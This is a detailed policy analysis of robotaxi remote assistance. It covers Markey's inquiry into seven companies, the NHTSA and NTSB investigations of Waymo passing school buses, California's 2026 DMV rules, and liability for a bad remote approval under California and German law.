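Waymo also listed its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, although the same letter gives the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet. Its stronger objection is that a senator may publish whatever he receives. Waymo, Aurora and Tesla offered further discussions. A regulator with rules for protecting trade secrets could collect the data and publish only totals.

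May Mobility is right that the numbers are hard to compare. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, whereas Waymo's count of requests includes those its cars resolve before anyone answers. A former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. In a footnote to his letter, Markey contrasts this with the 21 disengagements that Waymo reported over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. He calls the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may count different things, because a car can receive remote help without its automated system switching off.

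This is a good argument for a common definition, but it only weakly supports publishing nothing, because a company's own figures can still be compared over time if it keeps counting the same way.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that because companies promise to remove human error from driving, the public should know how much their cars still depend on people. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave a more practical reason for disclosure in Nusca's (2026) *What California regulators want from Waymo*. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about limitations such as the need for remote support.

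A request rate alone would be a poor measure of that dependence. Suppose one company's cars send 100 requests per 1,000 miles and resolve 95 of them before a person answers, while another's send 10 and need an answer to all of them. The first company's cars send ten times as many requests but need half as many answers. Waymo's objection to the raw number is therefore fair. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's plan, which would have addressed much of the problem, and Waymo withheld that too.

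A low rate of requests also would not show that a service is safe. Koopman warned of the temptation to make cars request help less often, and publishing the rate could strengthen it.

A city could still use the rate, together with the average handling time, to estimate how quickly requests would pile up in a power cut and how many assistants a company would need to keep its cars out of the way of ambulances.

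### Which of Markey's findings hold up

Markey reported on 31 March that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars get help and that only Waymo uses assistants abroad. The companies' replies support both findings, but Nuro's leaves a little doubt about the second, because it said only that assistants "who supervise vehicles in the United States" are based there.

Markey's office also wrote that every company claimed its software would ignore dangerous advice. Six of the seven letters contain some version of that claim, but Tesla's does not. Tesla's letter describes speed limits, connection tests and checks on the car's condition, none of which would reveal that an operator had misjudged the scene. Tesla may have made the claim in follow-up correspondence, which the office also used.

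The report's claim that companies are hiding their cars' "true level of autonomy" is an inference. Under J3016, a Level 4 car that requested advice every mile would still be Level 4. Markey has a better case if "autonomy" means how well a car drives without help, but the letters contain no figures that would settle the question.

Several companies told Markey that their cars stop safely if they lose their connection. His office took this as an implicit admission that high latency is dangerous. But a company might equally stop a disconnected car because it could get stuck later with nobody to help. The policy therefore shows that the company expects to need remote staff at some point, but it doesn't show that a late message would cause a crash.

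The report is weakest on the Austin case. It asks whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images, even though it cites an NTSB account that the assistant was in Michigan. It also asks why the car followed the advice, which is a more important question, and neither the letters nor the NTSB has answered it.

### Requests for federal action

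On the day he published the report, Markey asked Jonathan Morrison, head of the road safety regulator NHTSA, to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he would soon introduce a bill to set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the latency of their connections, and to require companies to report on their operations. The announcement gave no specific limits, such as a maximum latency, so it is hard to judge what the bill would change.

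Representative Buddy Carter had already written to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on 16 February, requesting an investigation of foreign-based assistants but setting no deadline (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Carter warned that people abroad might "directly" control vehicles on American streets, which Waymo denied to Markey the next day. He cited a fatal crash in California in October 2025 as an example of the danger, but a commercial driver behind the wheel caused that crash, so it provides little evidence about remote advice.

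His more useful question, about privacy, was whether foreign staff can see or hear recordings from inside the cars. Waymo told Markey that its assistants sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, which suggests that some of them see the cabin. It did not say which centres do this work or whether they receive sound.

### The defect investigation and the school bus recall

NHTSA can demand records from a company and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. On 17 October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus whose lights were flashing. The car drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near pupils who were getting off.

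The investigators had only this one report, which involved no crash or injury. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Austin's school district soon documented 19 more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it had a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop, according to The Star. In early December, NHTSA sent Waymo a longer list of questions and gave it until 20 January 2026 to reply, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). It asked for records of similar incidents and details of how Waymo had responded.

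Waymo filed recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Nobody had to bring a car in, because Waymo had finished updating the software more than three weeks earlier. The filing put the defect and its remedy on the federal record, so NHTSA could later ask whether the remedy had worked.

The recall covered only software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. At least one of those probably happened before the recalled software was released, which suggests either an older version of the same fault or a different one.

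### Why violations continued after the fix

Waymo's cars committed at least four more violations in Austin between the update and late January, according to CBS News. The update fixed only the decision to start moving again to avoid holding up the bus, so other software faults or a wrong answer from remote staff could still cause violations.

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to examine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces PE25013, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix, but it did not publish the total.

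The period after the fix was much longer than the one before it, which could explain why most of the incidents came after the fix. About 90 days passed between the release of the recalled software and the completed update, and about 350 between the update and the new query. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout both periods, about 80% would have come after the fix at an unchanged daily rate, and about two-thirds if the fix had halved the rate. School holidays, a growing fleet and closer attention from schools all complicate the comparison. The fix may therefore have helped a good deal, though it clearly didn't end the violations.

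Reports describe the query as an examination of Waymo's software, not its remote staff. But the Austin case involving the assistant happened on 12 January, after the update, so an investigation into what caused the later incidents ought to include the assistant's answer. This may be the most likely way for NHTSA to examine remote assistance, even if it never opens the industry-wide investigation that Markey requested.

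### The safety board's investigation

The NTSB opened its investigation of the Austin incidents on 23 January 2026. The board can obtain records and recommend changes, but it cannot fine a company or order a recall. Within six weeks it had published the wording of the car's question, the assistant's answer and the assistant's location. Markey's letters yielded no comparable details about any incident.

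Waymo and the Austin school district are both parties to the investigation, so investigators can compare Waymo's records with video from the district's buses.

The NTSB has not issued a final report or any safety recommendations in the case, and its page on the case was still marked preliminary in September 2026. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so it may end between late January and late March 2027. The NTSB has said it intends to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents, and its recommendations could cover remote assistance as well as software.

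Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported in March that the board was also still investigating the collision with a child in Santa Monica. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately. According to Blad, its investigation covers the car's behaviour near schools and Waymo's response after the impact. A remote assistant took part in that response, so federal investigators may examine what remote staff did in this case too.

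### What California asked for

The CPUC has obtained figures that Markey could not, including Waymo's count of stoppages during San Francisco's power cut. It also publishes, every quarter, the number of Waymo's "remote assistance stops" in California. Competitors can read that figure, which weakens Waymo's argument for keeping a similar national total secret.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can act more forcefully because it controls the permits for driverless cars on the road. On 11 November it added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles the next day.

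The DMV had restricted Waymo's freeway driving once before, after similar incidents in May. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could miss closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA warned that a car might then keep driving "at speed" inside the closed area. Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, then began bringing them back in late July. The November incidents happened after that fix, which is probably why the DMV now wants evidence that the fix works.

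Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show the agency that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The DMV's published demands do not mention remote assistance. This makes sense if the cars never detected the closures, because they would not have requested help. But if a car did send a request and an assistant told it to continue, better detection alone would not solve the problem. Waymo logs every interaction between assistants and cars, so the DMV could find out which happened by requesting the logs for the cars involved.

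### The figures outsiders would need

None of these inquiries has produced enough data to judge remote assistance as a whole. An outsider would need at least five statistics from each company to make that judgment, and little of this information is public.

| Figure | What it would help to judge | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | How much work the cars create | Waymo's stops in California, but not all its requests |
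| Share answered by a person | How far the cars depend on people | Waymo's statement that its cars resolve a "vast majority" themselves |
| Share of answers the cars follow | How much influence assistants have | Nothing |
| Error rate for each type of question | How good the assistants' judgement is | Nothing |
| Waiting time, including the longest waits | Whether cars block roads while they wait | Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" |

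Average waiting times would not be enough. If 99 of 100 requests take five seconds to answer and one takes 20 minutes, the average is only about 17 seconds, but the car that waited 20 minutes may have blocked a junction the whole time.

The figures would also need to be linked so that outsiders could see whether the cars reject wrong answers. Suppose one company's cars drive a million miles and receive 10,000 answers, of which reviewers later find 50 to be wrong. If the cars rejected 30 of those, they acted on 20 wrong answers, or one every 50,000 miles. Another company's assistants might make only 25 mistakes over the same distance and number of answers. If its cars rejected only five of those, they would also have acted on 20 wrong answers, even though the assistants' error rate was half as high.

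## What does the law require, and who is responsible for a bad suggestion?

California and Germany both allow a person to approve a driverless car's path without treating that person as its driver. If the path proves dangerous, the company usually answers to the regulator and pays the injured person, though German law also gives duties to the individual who approved it. The United States has no general federal rules on who may work as a remote assistant.

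### Is a remote assistant ever a driver?

Shortly after the Senate hearing of February 2026, Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's remote assistants are sometimes drivers. He accepts that they don't steer or brake, but reasons that if a car needs to know the colour of a traffic light and an assistant supplies it, the assistant has completed the driving task and so has filled a driver's role.

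Waymo told the senators that an assistant's information is "just one additional input". Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input, because a modern car's computer combines it with many others to calculate how much torque to send to the wheels. His comparison shows that a single input can be decisive, although a driver adjusts a pedal continuously and an assistant usually answers once.

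Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help, then return to Level 4. At Level 2, software steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to supervise it constantly. The SAE standard allows a car to change level during a journey.

The companies reply that the ADS performs the whole driving task at all times and can reject advice. Nuro told Markey in a letter that its software is "the only driver and operator of the vehicle" in driverless mode. Koopman had asked to see Waymo deny in writing that its assistants are drivers, and later that month Waymo wrote to Markey, "We do not utilize remote drivers."

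Neither statement settles who is legally responsible. Koopman points out that a car cannot be legally responsible for anything because it is not a legal person. When an autonomous vehicle has no one in the driver's seat, California's Vehicle Code instead defines the operator as the person who causes the technology to engage. For a robotaxi, that is presumably the company.

The Level 2 claim is the weakest part of Koopman's case. A Level 2 car needs someone to watch the whole road, whereas a Waymo assistant answers a question about one scene while the ADS keeps monitoring for hazards. But his argument about decisive inputs doesn't depend on the car's automation level.

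### Three kinds of answer

The argument is strongest for factual answers. California's definition of the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects and events, and the car in Austin needed help with exactly that when it sent its query about the school bus. That case showed that a car's ability to reject advice offers little protection when it has requested a fact.

With plan approval, the person only decides whether the vehicle goes ahead. That decision can still matter a great deal, as when May Mobility's assistants approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

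Drawing a path looks most like driving, but the companies' reply is strongest here because the ADS can check the path for obstacles. It has more trouble checking whether the path is legal. For example, a lane closed by a road crew may be empty and appear safe in the sensor data.

A remote assistant can do very little of the driving and still decide the outcome. Regulators would do better to ask which of the assistant's answers the car can check than whether the assistant resembles a driver.

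The label still has practical consequences. In California, anyone who counts as a remote driver needs a state permit and a good driving record. A company testing without anyone in the driver's seat must also certify that its cars work at Level 4 or 5, which would be hard to justify if they counted as Level 2 whenever they requested remote help.

### California's definitions

The California DMV replaced its rules on driverless cars in 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules' approval on 28 April. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in April 2018.

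Article 3.7 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* governs testing. A company may not charge passengers during testing, so paid services run under Article 3.8. The definitions in Article 3.7 apply to both articles.

Under those definitions, a remote assistant gives a car information or advice, or alerts the ADS that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. A remote driver performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time.

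The words "part or all" leave some room for Koopman's argument, but the DMV probably didn't intend that reading. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that after companies complained about a mismatch in the earlier draft, the department changed both definitions to match the SAE standard, which treats advice and driving as separate jobs.

The rules also define a driver as someone in "actual physical control" of a car that is not in autonomous mode. An assistant who clicks "approve" does not have that control, so the companies have the better case under California's current rules.

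The text covers remote driving less clearly, because a remotely driven car seems to be in neither autonomous nor conventional mode. A car is in autonomous mode when the ADS performs the driving task, and in conventional mode when a person in the driver's seat controls it.

### Who may give advice in California

California regulates remote assistants much more lightly than remote drivers. The table shows what Article 3.7 requires for cars. Heavy trucks have additional rules.

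| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | None | Remote Driver Permit |
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid for the past three years |
| Driving record | No rule | No more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash |
| Drink- or drug-driving | No rule | No conviction in the past ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |
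| Fatigue | No rule | Company must describe the risks and how it will reduce them |

The rules do not specify which country must issue an assistant's licence. Companies must record the "jurisdiction of issuance", which suggests that the DMV expects licences from more than one jurisdiction. A Philippine licence therefore seems to satisfy the wording, although Markey considers it inadequate.

Training must cover the ADS, the tools and how to escalate a problem. Article 3.7 does not mention local traffic law, which is surprising because assistants may have to interpret American signs from another country. The required assessment of whether a person is ready for each type of request might cover traffic law, but the company designs that assessment.

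Companies must also explain to the DMV how they assign requests and decide how many people to have on duty. The state sets no minimum number of assistants per car.

A remote assistant in California must now be able to stop a car in its path and keep it stopped, with its automated functions inactive. This ability would have helped in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021, when a Waymo van kept driving away from the crew sent to rescue it. The command is more than advice because the car can't overrule it, but it still falls within the state's definition of remote assistance, which includes telling the automated driving system to stop safely.

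Before testing without a driver, a company must describe its safety case, a structured argument that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover what triggers a request for remote help, how quickly people respond, and the average and maximum latency between car and assistant. Markey asked for much of this information and got only part of it. The public may not learn more from the DMV's files, because companies can redact what they consider trade secrets if they justify each redaction.

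### Thirty seconds for the fire brigade

During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for cars have had to certify that staff will answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. Emergency workers beside a car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through its voice device. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* confirms that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

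The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as directed. Without these requirements, a company could meet the limit by having a receptionist answer and put callers on hold.

Emergency officials may also send a message that closes an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The time limit applies only to giving this order, so a car stuck in traffic might take much longer to get out.

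No comparable limit applies when the car itself needs help. A company must describe its response times in the safety case, but Article 3.7 does not specify how long a car may wait in a junction for an answer.

### A notice instead of a ticket

Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, reported that California's police would be able to cite companies for moving violations. The DMV's "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" is milder than an ordinary traffic ticket. From 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law may issue this notice to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

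These notices matter because the DMV can then ask for video and sensor data, demand an explanation, or restrict the company's permit. The section on them sets no fine and does not send anyone to traffic court.

An officer must record the time, place and alleged violation and confirm that the automated technology was engaged. The rule does not require the notice to show whether a remote assistant was involved, and an officer at the roadside would have no way to tell. If a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus, the DMV would learn of the answer only if it asked or the company volunteered the information.

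### What the monthly reports will miss

California also made companies that test driverless cars report "vehicle immobilizations" every month, starting 120 days after the new rules took effect. They must report how long each stop lasted, whether they tried remote assistance, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

An immobilisation counts only if the car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. This would exclude most of Waymo's stoppages during the San Francisco power cut, because the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them.

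The DMV also dropped its disengagement reports because they offered little useful information about safety. The new reports cover system failures in which a test driver takes over from inside the car. Neither the old reports nor the new ones count requests to remote staff or the staff's wrong answers.

The DMV can still demand such information when it investigates an incident, and a company that doesn't respond risks losing its permit. The DMV may also act against a company's permit if its employees, agents or contractors do something dangerous or dangerously fail to act. Waymo therefore could not avoid DMV action by arguing that a Philippine vendor employed the assistant.

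Suspension normally requires 15 days' notice, but the department can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. Nusca reported that the department used that term for Waymo's freeway driving in November. The California DMV says the new rules also let it impose narrower restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, location or speed.

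### Federal law

American states traditionally license drivers, while the federal government regulates vehicles. Neither system clearly covers remote assistants, and NHTSA has no general standard for their training, licensing or working hours.

NHTSA has set conditions for one company, Zoox, whose robotaxi needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox told Markey that this was the first demonstration exemption NHTSA had granted to a domestic manufacturer. It said the exemption expressly permits TeleGuidance and imposes training and reporting requirements. Zoox did not describe those requirements in its letter, so readers can't compare them with California's.

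The exemption shows that NHTSA can regulate remote assistance when a company needs its permission. Waymo, which has the largest American fleet, doesn't need the same exemption because its cars have ordinary controls, so NHTSA can't use one to regulate Waymo's remote assistance.

Waymo also told Markey that it supports the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, which restricts certain technology linked to China or Russia. That rule covers who supplies a car's hardware and software, so it would not stop a company from employing an assistant in the Philippines.

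The bill that Markey announced would fill more of the gap. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, proposed in the House, is broader and would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. That could bring remote assistance under federal review if the safety case had to cover it, as it must in California.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. These rules are the closest legal counterpart to plan approval because they specify who proposes a manoeuvre, who approves it and when the car must refuse it.

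Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle's autonomous driving function and approve its manoeuvres. The vehicle has to drive without a human driver or constant human monitoring, so the supervisor is not its driver. Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on a trial basis under a separate ordinance, which treats the person at the remote controls as the driver.

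Section 1e requires a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. A supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre in some other situations that the vehicle can't manage, much as an American assistant suggests a path. The vehicle must check the supervisor's manoeuvre and not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

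Section 1f requires the individual supervisor to assess the proposed manoeuvre. The supervisor may release it only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. The vehicle's keeper, normally the company operating it, must ensure that someone carries out these duties.

German law is clearer than California's approach, which requires training but doesn't specify when an assistant should decline. It also explicitly covers cases where a stuck car may need to break a rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.

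German law fits factual questions less well. The supervisor releases manoeuvres, whereas the assistant in Austin only identified what the car's sensors had detected. A German court would have to decide whether such an answer counted as releasing the manoeuvre that followed.

The Act also requires the keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, along with technical data such as latency. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the vehicles, can ask for these records. American companies have refused to publish similar figures, so German officials may find it easier to learn how often cars need human approval.

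### Britain, the United Nations and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. If nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The same company may fill both roles.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. An assistant who waits for requests would probably not change the vehicle's status, but one who watched it continuously, ready to stop it, might. The government planned to start small pilot services in spring 2026 and bring the Act fully into use in the second half of 2027, so operators' detailed duties are still developing.

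A United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's main vehicle forum for a vote scheduled for June. If adopted then, the regulation would normally enter into force around January 2027 in the countries that choose to apply it. It covers vehicle approval and how manufacturers manage safety. Each country would still decide who pays after a crash and whether a remote assistant has committed an offence.

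China leaves much of the detail to cities. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, hold the owner or manager of a fully driverless car responsible for traffic violations and for damage when the car is at fault. The owner or manager can then seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The ratio of one remote safety operator to three robotaxis appears to come from a 2023 national guideline. These rules don't clearly settle how much blame a remote operator bears for bad advice.

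### One bad approval in California

Suppose a driverless car is carrying a passenger for free during a test, so Article 3.7 applies. A broken-down lorry blocks its lane, and cones close the next lane for roadworks. The car stops and proposes a path through the closed lane. An assistant in the Philippines sees no workers in that lane and approves the path. Six seconds after the car sets off, a cyclist rides out from behind a parked digger. The car brakes but hits her and breaks her wrist.

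A police officer could issue the company a notice of noncompliance because the car entered the closed lane. The assistant would probably not receive a traffic ticket, because the car was in autonomous mode and nobody was in physical control of it. Prosecutors could in principle charge a person whose extreme carelessness caused an injury, but they would find it difficult to charge someone who worked abroad and had looked for only a few seconds at a lane that appeared empty.

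The company would also have to send the DMV a crash report. The department could ask whether the assistant was certified for this type of request, and why the car proposed using a closed lane. California requires an ADS to be designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary for safety. The rule has no exception for manoeuvres that a remote assistant approves, so the company could be at fault even if the assistant followed the company's instructions exactly.

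Investigators may lack the evidence to tell whether the digger hid the cyclist from the assistant or the assistant overlooked her. They need both the car's sensor data and a record of the assistant's screen. A company must keep the sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, which include this approval, and preserve it for three years, but the rule does not cover the screen. May Mobility, for example, told Markey that it records its assistants' screens but does not keep the raw data streamed to them after a session ends.

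The cyclist would most likely sue the company. She could argue that the assistant was negligent, that the company trained or supervised staff badly, or that the software was defective because it proposed the path. Before testing in California, companies must show that they can pay $5 million in damages, so there should be enough money to cover a broken wrist. A court might reduce her compensation if she was also careless. If a jury valued her injury at $200,000 and put a quarter of the blame on her for riding in the closed lane, she would receive $150,000.

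An employer normally pays for its employees' negligence at work. A vendor employs the assistant, so the company might argue that the vendor should pay. Waymo supervises its vendors' work closely, which would make that argument harder for Waymo to make. The company and the vendor may have a contract that divides such costs between them, but it would not bind the cyclist.

### The same approval in Germany

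In Germany, the closed lane is the kind of obstacle that leads to a release. The car may propose driving through it, and the technical supervisor must decide whether the data are good enough to make a safe judgement. If the digger hid much of the lane, the supervisor should probably have refused.

The police could investigate the supervisor for negligently causing bodily harm, an offence that is not limited to drivers. Prosecutors would have to show that the supervisor was personally at fault, so a careful decision that turned out badly should not lead to a conviction. They might also investigate whoever designed the console if it failed to show the hidden area.

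The cyclist would have an easier claim than in California. A vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries its operation causes, even if the keeper was not at fault. The limit is €10 million per accident for a vehicle in autonomous operation. She would not have to prove whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake, though her own carelessness could reduce the payment. She could also sue the supervisor for negligence, and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too.

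| Who asks | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Notice to the company; charges against the assistant unlikely | Possible investigation of the supervisor |
| Regulator | The company answers to the DMV | The keeper and manufacturer answer to the authorities |
| Injured cyclist | Claims against the company, usually by proving fault or a defect | Claims against the keeper without proving fault |

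### Where the law is unsettled

Courts in both places have yet to decide how carefully a remote assistant should look before approving a path. A driver at the scene could lean forward to see past the digger. An assistant can see only what the cameras show, so a court might compare the assistant with a careful person at the same console. That standard would be fair to the assistant but could leave the company responsible for a console that gave too little information.

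It is also unclear how far the assistant and the car's engineers may rely on each other to prevent a mistake. If each reasonably trusted the other, a claim based on one person's negligence could fail even though the system as a whole was unsafe. The German cyclist is better protected here because her claim against the keeper doesn't depend on identifying a negligent person.

Supervisors' personal duties also affect how they answer. A supervisor who may face a police investigation after a bad release, but only a complaint after an unnecessary refusal, has good reason to refuse whenever the view is imperfect. That should prevent some injuries, but it would also leave more cars stuck behind broken-down lorries, where they might block an ambulance.
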